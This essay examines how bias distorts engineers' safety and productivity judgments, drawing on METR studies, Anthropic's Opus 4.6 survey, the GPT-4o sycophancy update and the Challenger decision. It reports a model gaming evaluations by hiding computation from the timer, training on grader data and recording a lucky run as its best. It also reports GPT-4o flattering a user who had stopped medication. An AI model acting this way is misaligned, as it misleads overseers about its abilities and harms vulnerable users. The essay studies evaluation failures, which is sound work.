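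Both intervals include zero effect, but METR believes selection effects probably made these estimates lower than the true speedup. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

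METR concluded that developers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than those in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. Some developers reported enormous speedups, but METR doubted these reports because of what its first trial had found.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) nevertheless surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work, because someone may use AI to quickly produce an impressive chart that nobody needs. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median respondent estimated an increase in value of 1.3 times.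 This estimate does not contradict the trial, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, but it gives some reason for caution.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made their estimates more accurate. It also suggests that they may have overcorrected, may do different kinds of work, or may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. Confirmation bias could also have lowered their answers, because they work for the organisation that discovered the gap between belief and measurement. No one measured respondents' actual gains, so the survey cannot show whose estimates were most accurate.

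METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another appeared to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected the gain was in quantity, not value. The survey sample is far from representative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks.

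Newer tools may well have made many of these respondents much faster. However good current tools are, the first trial is still evidence that experienced engineers can use a tool for weeks and misjudge whether it helps or hinders them.

### From lost time to safety

Almost all of this research measured time, money or code quality, and none of it tested whether engineers had wrongly judged a dangerous system to be safe. A developer who misjudges an editing tool loses an afternoon and has little reason to investigate, whereas someone approving a powerful AI model may have colleagues, written criteria and a strong motive to be careful. These safeguards might reduce the error, but the software studies don't show by how much.

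The research on confirming tests is the most relevant to safety, since a safety evaluation is also a search for failures. An evaluator who tries only ordinary requests may never see the dangerous behaviour, just as a developer who enters only valid ages may never find a bug that invalid ages trigger. But companies can also hire evaluators specifically to make a model misbehave, and these evaluators may not share the habits of developers checking their own code.

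Errors about productivity can matter for safety because AI companies want to know how much AI is accelerating their own research. According to METR's survey report, Anthropic published the results of staff productivity surveys in the system cards for several models, which are documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. If employees overestimate how much AI helps them, such a survey will make AI-driven research look faster than it is, which would exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers.

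Interviews with AI practitioners address safety-related decisions more directly, but they are weak evidence. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or govern AI systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection and seldom enforced ethical standards. Several had to justify work on fairness to employers who cared about deadlines and budgets. The dissertation is mainly about AI systems that treat social groups unfairly, not about errors in engineers' judgment. It also relies heavily on the interviewees' accounts of their own workplaces, and people may find it easier to blame an employer's deadlines than their own reasoning.

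## How can bias distort a safety evaluation?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached a capability threshold for automating AI research. The company could no longer tell from its automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic published the results and let METR see additional material, so outsiders can follow, almost step by step, how engineers' judgment shaped the evaluation.

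### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. A model with this ability might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could not keep up. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, crossing the threshold would require the company to maintain a certain standard of security, which it already did. The company would also have to identify the main risks from a model that pursued harmful goals of its own, and show how it had reduced them.

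Anthropic had been testing its models on research tasks that an entry-level researcher should manage. A model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher, though passing them didn't mean it could do the whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It made the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution. It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it had reached the threshold. It still fell short on a few tasks, including the harder part of writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic concluded that the tests were no longer useful for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold.

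Anthropic instead asked 16 of its technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and work through a long task. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic describes no follow-up with the other eleven. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

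Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. It rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Anthropic openly called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it expected models in the near future to cross it. It also wrote the risk analysis that its policy requires for a model above the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says it did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the model could do. A wrong survey result would therefore have changed little about the safeguards on Opus 4.6, but it matters more for how much anyone should trust the "very low" rating.

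### METR's objections

METR, which ran the productivity trials described earlier, reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts METR's objections by severity. A critical issue would have made METR disagree with the main conclusion, a significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty, and a minor issue probably changes nothing. METR found no critical issues.

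METR also criticised the survey's wording, though it considered this a minor issue. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the company's name for a stricter level of safeguards. In the introduction, it told employees that the survey would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. In a label above the most important question, it wrote that it wanted to understand which of an entry-level researcher's abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and introduction could nudge employees towards ruling ASL-4 out, although it did not object to telling people what a survey is for. It also thought the label could anchor employees on a low opinion of the model.

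The answer options worried METR more. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent. The estimates behind sixteen such answers could average anywhere from 0 to almost 50 percent. METR rated this a significant issue. Anthropic's "very low" rating depended on the model being unable to replace a researcher, although a 49 percent chance that it can is not a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

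The first round of answers was more informative in one way, because it set a lower limit on the average. If "likely" means at least 50 percent, five such answers out of sixteen imply an average of at least 5 × 50 ÷ 16, or about 16 percent. The follow-up removed that limit. If all five had misread the question, the limit was never valid, but the survey still could not show that the true figure was close to zero.

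METR also questioned the decision to follow up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, provided by Anthropic, but found no reason to think anyone had pressed the employees strongly. It rated this issue minor.

The exchange also revealed a counting error. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. In fact, fifteen employees put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR rated this a significant issue but left it out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

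The updated review also omits a smaller discrepancy that METR expected Anthropic to fix. The survey asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out that word, so employees appeared to have ruled out more than they had. Both mistakes made the case for low risk look stronger. Two mistakes are too few to establish a pattern, and haste could explain them just as well as motivated reasoning.

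METR rated the sample size a minor issue. It matters because a small sample can miss a minority view. If a share *p* of all technical staff would answer yes, the chance that 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. For *p* = 17 percent this is about 5 percent, so even if all 16 answered no, roughly one in six technical staff could still believe the answer is yes.

Anthropic also did not choose its sample at random. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well. The change may have made the sample more representative, but it makes the answers hard to compare with earlier ones.

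METR's other significant objection to the survey was that employees may misjudge what AI can do for their work, as developers did in METR's first productivity trial. It especially doubted that employees could estimate the best performance anyone could get from a model they had barely used. Those developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and the same error in the survey would exaggerate the danger.

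METR raised two further objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers. Progress could become much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. An employee's truthful answer that Opus 4.6 could not replace a colleague would therefore not rule out this danger.

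METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had only had the evidence in the Risk Report. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Some unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested that the risk was low. METR's agreement is good evidence that the conclusion was correct, but months of public use could not have informed the original decision to release the model.

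### Checking only the unwelcome answers

It is sensible to question an employee whose answers contradict each other, but some of the people who gave the expected answer may have made mistakes too, and nobody questioned them.

Suppose a company surveys 100 employees about whether a model has a dangerous ability, and 30 of them would say yes after careful thought. On a first, quick answer, 20 percent of people on each side slip and choose the wrong option. The survey then records 24 correct yeses (80 percent of 30) and 14 mistaken ones (20 percent of 70), for a total of 38. Suppose also that everyone who gets a second chance gives their considered answer. The result depends on whom the company asks again:

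| Whom the company asks again | Final number of yeses |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 38 |
| Only those who said yes | 24 |
| Only those who said no | 44 |
| Everyone | 30 |

Asking only the people who said yes removes the 14 mistaken yeses but leaves 6 mistaken noes. An organisation that wanted to show the model was dangerous could ask only the people who said no and arrive at 44. Nobody would have to lie or pressure a colleague in either case, and every correction would be accurate.

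In general, if a share *q* of people hold the view and a share *e* slip, following up only the yeses gives an estimate of *q*(1 − *e*), which is always too low by *qe*. With no follow-up, the estimate is off by *e*(1 − 2*q*) when fewer than half hold the view. A one-sided follow-up is therefore more accurate than none whenever *q* is less than one third. In the example, it is off by 6 people instead of 8.

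Anthropic's follow-up may therefore have improved its estimate, especially if very few employees really believed that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. But it could only lower the number of yes answers. When a company is deciding whether a model is safe enough, an error that always makes the model look safer is worse than an error of similar size that could go either way. Contacting the other eleven employees as well would have removed this bias with little extra effort.

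The calculation assumes that a second conversation brings out what people really think. If a quarter of the 24 employees whose considered answer was yes withdrew it to avoid an argument, the count would fall to 18. The pressure that concerns METR and one-sided checking could each distort a survey without the other.

### Other weak points in an evaluation

Evaluators can demand more proof of an unwelcome result than of a welcome one, in surveys and elsewhere. They can also stop looking for a dangerous ability too soon, explain away results they dislike, or change the test after seeing the scores. Anthropic's documents contain examples that resemble each of these, although none proves a biased motive.

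#### Ending the search early

One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours of work, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. With the company's standard scaffolding, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup, lower than the 252-fold that Anthropic lists for the previous model, Opus 4.5. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, which Anthropic reported as a reason for doubt. Evaluators who had stopped after the standard test might have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one.

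Giving test participants less time can make a model look less capable. In a test of biological risk, Anthropic asked experts with doctoral-level training to write a complete laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for people using Opus 4.5 in an earlier round. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

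Anthropic mentions the difference in time alongside the detailed results and says that it may explain part of the gap. In the card's conclusions, it describes Opus 4.6 as slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 without this caveat, so someone who read only the conclusions would not learn that the newer model's users had less time. Anthropic cites this trial, along with the critical errors that remained, in judging that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. Nothing suggests that Anthropic shortened the trial to get a reassuring result.

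Some of Anthropic's other choices tend to have the opposite effect. It ran each of its automated research tests 30 times and usually reported the best score. It also tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and counted the highest score any of them got. These rules make evaluators less likely to miss a rare ability, whatever they hope to find.

#### Explaining away a bad result

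Anthropic also tracks how quickly its models improve, since a sudden acceleration could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. It explained how it interprets this measure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it described in April 2026. If progress has not accelerated, Anthropic is reasonably sure that AI is not causing an acceleration, but if it has, Anthropic investigates whether AI was the cause.

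This rule has a sound purpose, because more staff or computing power can also speed up progress. But it requires further inquiry only when the result is alarming, and steady progress might also need explaining. Anthropic itself expects research to yield less per unit of effort over time, so AI could be speeding up the work while other factors slow it down, and the overall pace would look normal.

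The online summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports an alarming rise in the rate of improvement, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, which Anthropic attributed to human research. Anthropic concluded that the danger from automated research did not yet apply, though with moderately less confidence than before. Its explanation may be correct, but a flat trend would not have needed an explanation.

Evaluators sometimes have to discard high scores. In one test, Mythos Preview was supposed to make training code faster, but moved the computation into a function that the timer did not measure. In another, it found the data that the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check every top-scoring run. Checking only the top scores can expose those that overstate the model's ability, but not runs in which a fault hid a real ability. Anthropic reduced this problem by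 automatically scanning all the runs for broken tools, refusals and other faults.

Anthropic also corrected at least one fault that could have made a model look weaker than it was. Its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, even when they could handle a million. Anthropic repeated the tests on Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores, which did not change its conclusions.

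Time pressure makes any such fault harder to find. Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers, working in a hurry, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it. It warned that teams on tight deadlines may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

#### Changing the test after seeing the scores

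The virus trial is also an example of a moving threshold. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing ability. The average fell from 8.4 with Claude Opus 4 to 5.6 with Opus 4.5. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model would have to help people considerably more before it caused concern. Anthropic said that further analysis and advice from experts had led it to think the new figure better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a complex procedure in a real laboratory.

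The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures were above both marks, but it could have affected the next major model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, people using that model averaged 4.3 failures, which is below the old mark but above the new one.

A company that learns more about a danger should update its tests, and the experts may well have been right. But when evaluators revise a threshold after watching scores approach it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient. Committing to a threshold in advance makes it easier to tell. Before another biology trial, Anthropic recorded that it would look for a significant difference between people with and without the model, and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. People with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single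 plan was likely to succeed. Readers can compare that result with a standard that Anthropic could not adjust afterwards.

The staff survey had no such standard. Anthropic wrote that it would expect "many affirmative responses" about a model that had crossed the threshold but never said how many, so nobody can know whether five confirmed yeses out of sixteen would have been enough.

### The staff survey after Opus 4.6

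Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of scaffolding work. Those five are 28 percent of the sample, close to the 31 percent who had initially answered "likely" or "already" about Opus 4.6.

This time Anthropic did not follow up with anyone. It suspected that a conversation would lower the numbers, as earlier conversations had, but published them unchanged. This removed the one-sided follow-up, although Anthropic still expected errors in only one direction. It concluded that the answers were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

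The survey had also become less important. Anthropic had revised its policy to replace the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one. A model would now have to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic said it placed Mythos Preview below this threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made the final judgment after talking with employees and observing their work.

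Anthropic considered this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to show to outsiders. An officer who talks to many colleagues may learn more than a multiple-choice survey of 18 people can show. But METR could criticise the survey because it had a title, a question and a list of possible answers, while one officer's overall impression gives outsiders much less to examine.

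To illustrate the judgment, Anthropic described several of the model's failures. In one, after making a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded an unusually fast run as a new best result, although its own notes gave a slower typical time. Anthropic found such cases by searching internal reports of problems. The examples give a concrete picture of the model's weaknesses, but they cannot show how often it succeeds, because a search through problem reports will find failures however capable a model is.

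The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a longer staff survey, but it was about Mythos Preview, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Employees thought Mythos Preview had almost an even chance of handling week-long, ambiguous tasks, but most did not expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The assessment of Opus 4.8 therefore depends partly on the earlier judgment of Mythos Preview, and any error in that judgment can carry over.

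By August, Anthropic was reporting a numerical score for how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for a later model called Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an unreleased internal model called Model 2. Such a score can show that models are gradually approaching a threshold, which a box marked "below 50 percent" cannot, but someone still has to decide which score is high enough to matter.

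The August report was also less reassuring than the one in February. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Any bias among its evaluators did not stop Anthropic from publishing a less favorable conclusion about its own models.

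## How can careful engineers still release an unsafe system?

An engineer who thinks a system is unsafe rarely decides alone whether to release it. Managers weigh that opinion against test scores, deadlines and the views of other teams, and the company may release it even though most of its staff would rather wait. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 online essay, tries to explain how this could happen at an AI company where everyone means well.

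The essay describes a hypothetical company with two options. Option A has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to cost the company 20 percent of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, A costs it 10 percent of that value on average and B costs it 20 percent. A company that cared only about money would therefore choose A, though its employees would presumably prefer B.

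### How a company can act against its employees' judgment

One way this can happen is that only the most optimistic engineers take the job. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and ten applicants estimate that chance at 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 19 percent. Their average is correct. But if only the three whose estimates are below 7 percent take the job, the staff's average will be less than 4 percent. All three are sincere, and they will hear little disagreement at work. The same kind of selection misled cardiologists about heart drugs.

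Engineers can also miss a danger when information is divided among teams. Recognising the danger may require three facts, each discovered by a different team. If the teams rarely talk, each knows only its own fact, which looks harmless by itself.

Employees who do see the danger face a coordination problem. If one refuses to take part, the company can hire someone more compliant, so the objector loses their job and the project continues. The company would have to stop if everyone refused together, but each person must decide without knowing what the others will do. The essay adds that even a lone refusal has some effect, because the company loses time and probably gets a less skilled replacement.

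When many people approve the same release, each can feel less responsible for finding its faults. Suppose a lone reviewer finds a certain fault 80 percent of the time. If five people review the system and each relies on the other four, each might find the fault only 30 percent of the time. Together they would find it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, hardly better than one careful person.

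Finally, a company may measure the benefits of a launch more easily than its dangers. It can collect user ratings within days, but safety concerns often begin as impressions that nobody can quantify. Managers who reward work that visibly helps the business will then tend to favour launching, whatever they privately think about safety.

None of this requires anyone to plot. The essay presents these mechanisms as proof that such a company is possible, not as a description of real ones, and its author does not know whether the overall pressure inside AI companies is towards recklessness or responsibility. In the comments below the essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao considers selective hiring very real, since many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many of those who care most leave under stress. Leogao doubts that divided information matters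 much for such fears, and knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on them, in complicated circumstances. Safety researchers at the company get support more easily if their work also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

These are one employee's impressions of one company. Another commenter thinks the essay misses a common motive, which is that many employees accept a risky project because they believe a less responsible company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt. They may be right, but people at several competing companies believe this about their own employer, which should make each of them less confident. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to believe it.

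### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one flawed release in unusual detail. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too inclined to flatter and agree with users. In one example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking the truth so powerfully. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

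The problem began in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an answer's score in training combines several reward signals. For this update, engineers added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

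Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

- honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

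The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* exceeds 0.375. Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to *w*, starting from zero. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, 0.72 to 0.58, but after both the flattering answer leads 0.66 to 0.64. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers talked to the model too, a step that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

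No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore chose to trust the favourable numbers over a few experts' unease. It began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday, 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

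It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreeableness), as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, consider an opt-in trial phase and announce even small updates.

Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 announce a small change to a model's default personality, which fits the promise to communicate more. It is much harder to see whether an uneasy tester can now stop a launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that OpenAI advertised its next model as warmer that November. Warmth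 need not mean sycophancy, but the company's testers again had the difficult task of telling the two apart.

### Why did OpenAI launch the update?

OpenAI mostly attributes the release to trusting its numbers too much. Its account of the decision supports this, since it launched despite a warning from people because users in the trial responded well. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the fault.

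The missing test also contributed. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Yet the company had no test for it that could stop a launch. Its engineers may have been short of time, considered the problem minor, or not known how to measure it. OpenAI says that emotional uses of ChatGPT were not a primary focus then.

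Georgetown Law notes that AI companies have a commercial incentive to make products users enjoy, and an agreeable chatbot is one way to do that. It also cites reports that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of advanced AI had left, and that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. These reports make a commercial explanation plausible, but they do not show what the people who approved the launch were thinking. Georgetown Law's open questions include who approved the update and what scores it had to reach.

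In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). In October, eight states sued the company, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to win users' trust, which it then abused (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young people. No court has yet upheld the states' allegations.

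The evidence so far best supports excessive trust in numbers as the main cause, with the missing test contributing, but it doesn't rule out the commercial explanation. OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that it did not want a model this sycophantic, but almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would rather admit to a mistake than to a commercial motive. The explanations also overlap, because a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was good or only that it pleased the customer. An engineer could therefore serve the company's commercial interest while sincerely believing that the data showed a better model.

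Hindsight makes the testers' warning look clearer than it was. Suppose 10 percent of updates have a serious fault of behaviour, and some tester feels uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty, given that a tester is uneasy, is then

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

A 23 percent chance of a serious fault justifies another week of testing, but most such warnings would be false alarms. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how strong this warning was.

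### How a fault became normal at NASA

The warning and the launch were close together at OpenAI, but NASA's managers had years of warnings before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Each shuttle had two booster rockets made of stacked steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, with the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

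In 1977, a test showed that a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The commission that later investigated the Challenger accident found no reply. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in one of these joints. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight.

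As more boosters came back with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Marshall stopped classifying the erosion as an anomaly, so it bypassed the system that would have brought it to the shuttle programme's managers. In 1985, after gas had damaged a backup ring as well, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

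The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People see a departure from the expected standard, nothing terrible happens, and they begin to treat it as the new standard, from which they measure the next departure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident (and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), Vaughan concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. They had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and after years of working with damaged O-rings, they had come to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

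A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 29 percent chance (0.95²⁴) that all 24 would succeed. The record was good evidence that most flights would succeed, but it could not show that the danger was small enough to ignore. The managers also had a reason to want the danger to be that small. The Los Angeles Times (1986), reporting the Commission's findings, described "unrelenting pressure" for more flights at a time when NASA was cutting back its safety programmes.

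### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had inspected the boosters from that flight and found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had leaked past the first. He compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

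The evidence had gaps. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected to creating a new temperature limit the evening before a launch, after 24 flights without one.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

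Lund's testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident helps explain the reversal. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund and the others found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. Lund noticed the switch only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible because five of the seals did not fail.

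When data are too weak to prove a system either safe or dangerous, the launch will proceed if engineers must prove danger and stop if they must prove safety. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it asked whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording implies that launching was the default and that the doubters had to supply the evidence.

The teleconference also shows how responsibility can be spread across many people. Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, and Thiokol's managers were responding to objections from Hardy and Mulloy. When Thiokol returned with its new advice, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The director of Marshall heard the next morning that the two sides had resolved the issue. Four more senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections.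 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This suggests a conflict of interest, which is compatible with Vaughan's account of gradually changing standards. The managers had a respectable argument for launching because people had tolerated the fault for years, and their wish to please NASA gave them a reason to accept that argument. Mason and Lund remembered their final discussion as calm and rational. They may have been right about its tone, since motivated reasoning does not feel like giving in to pressure.

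*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, instead reports that the Commission decided managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. "Had known" and "should have known" are different accusations, and hindsight makes it easy to mistake the second for the first. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risks argues that to prevent the Challenger disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings, not just on the one that proved correct. Acting on all of them would have been expensive, though delaying the launch until a warmer afternoon would not have been.

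### Company engineers who act for the regulator

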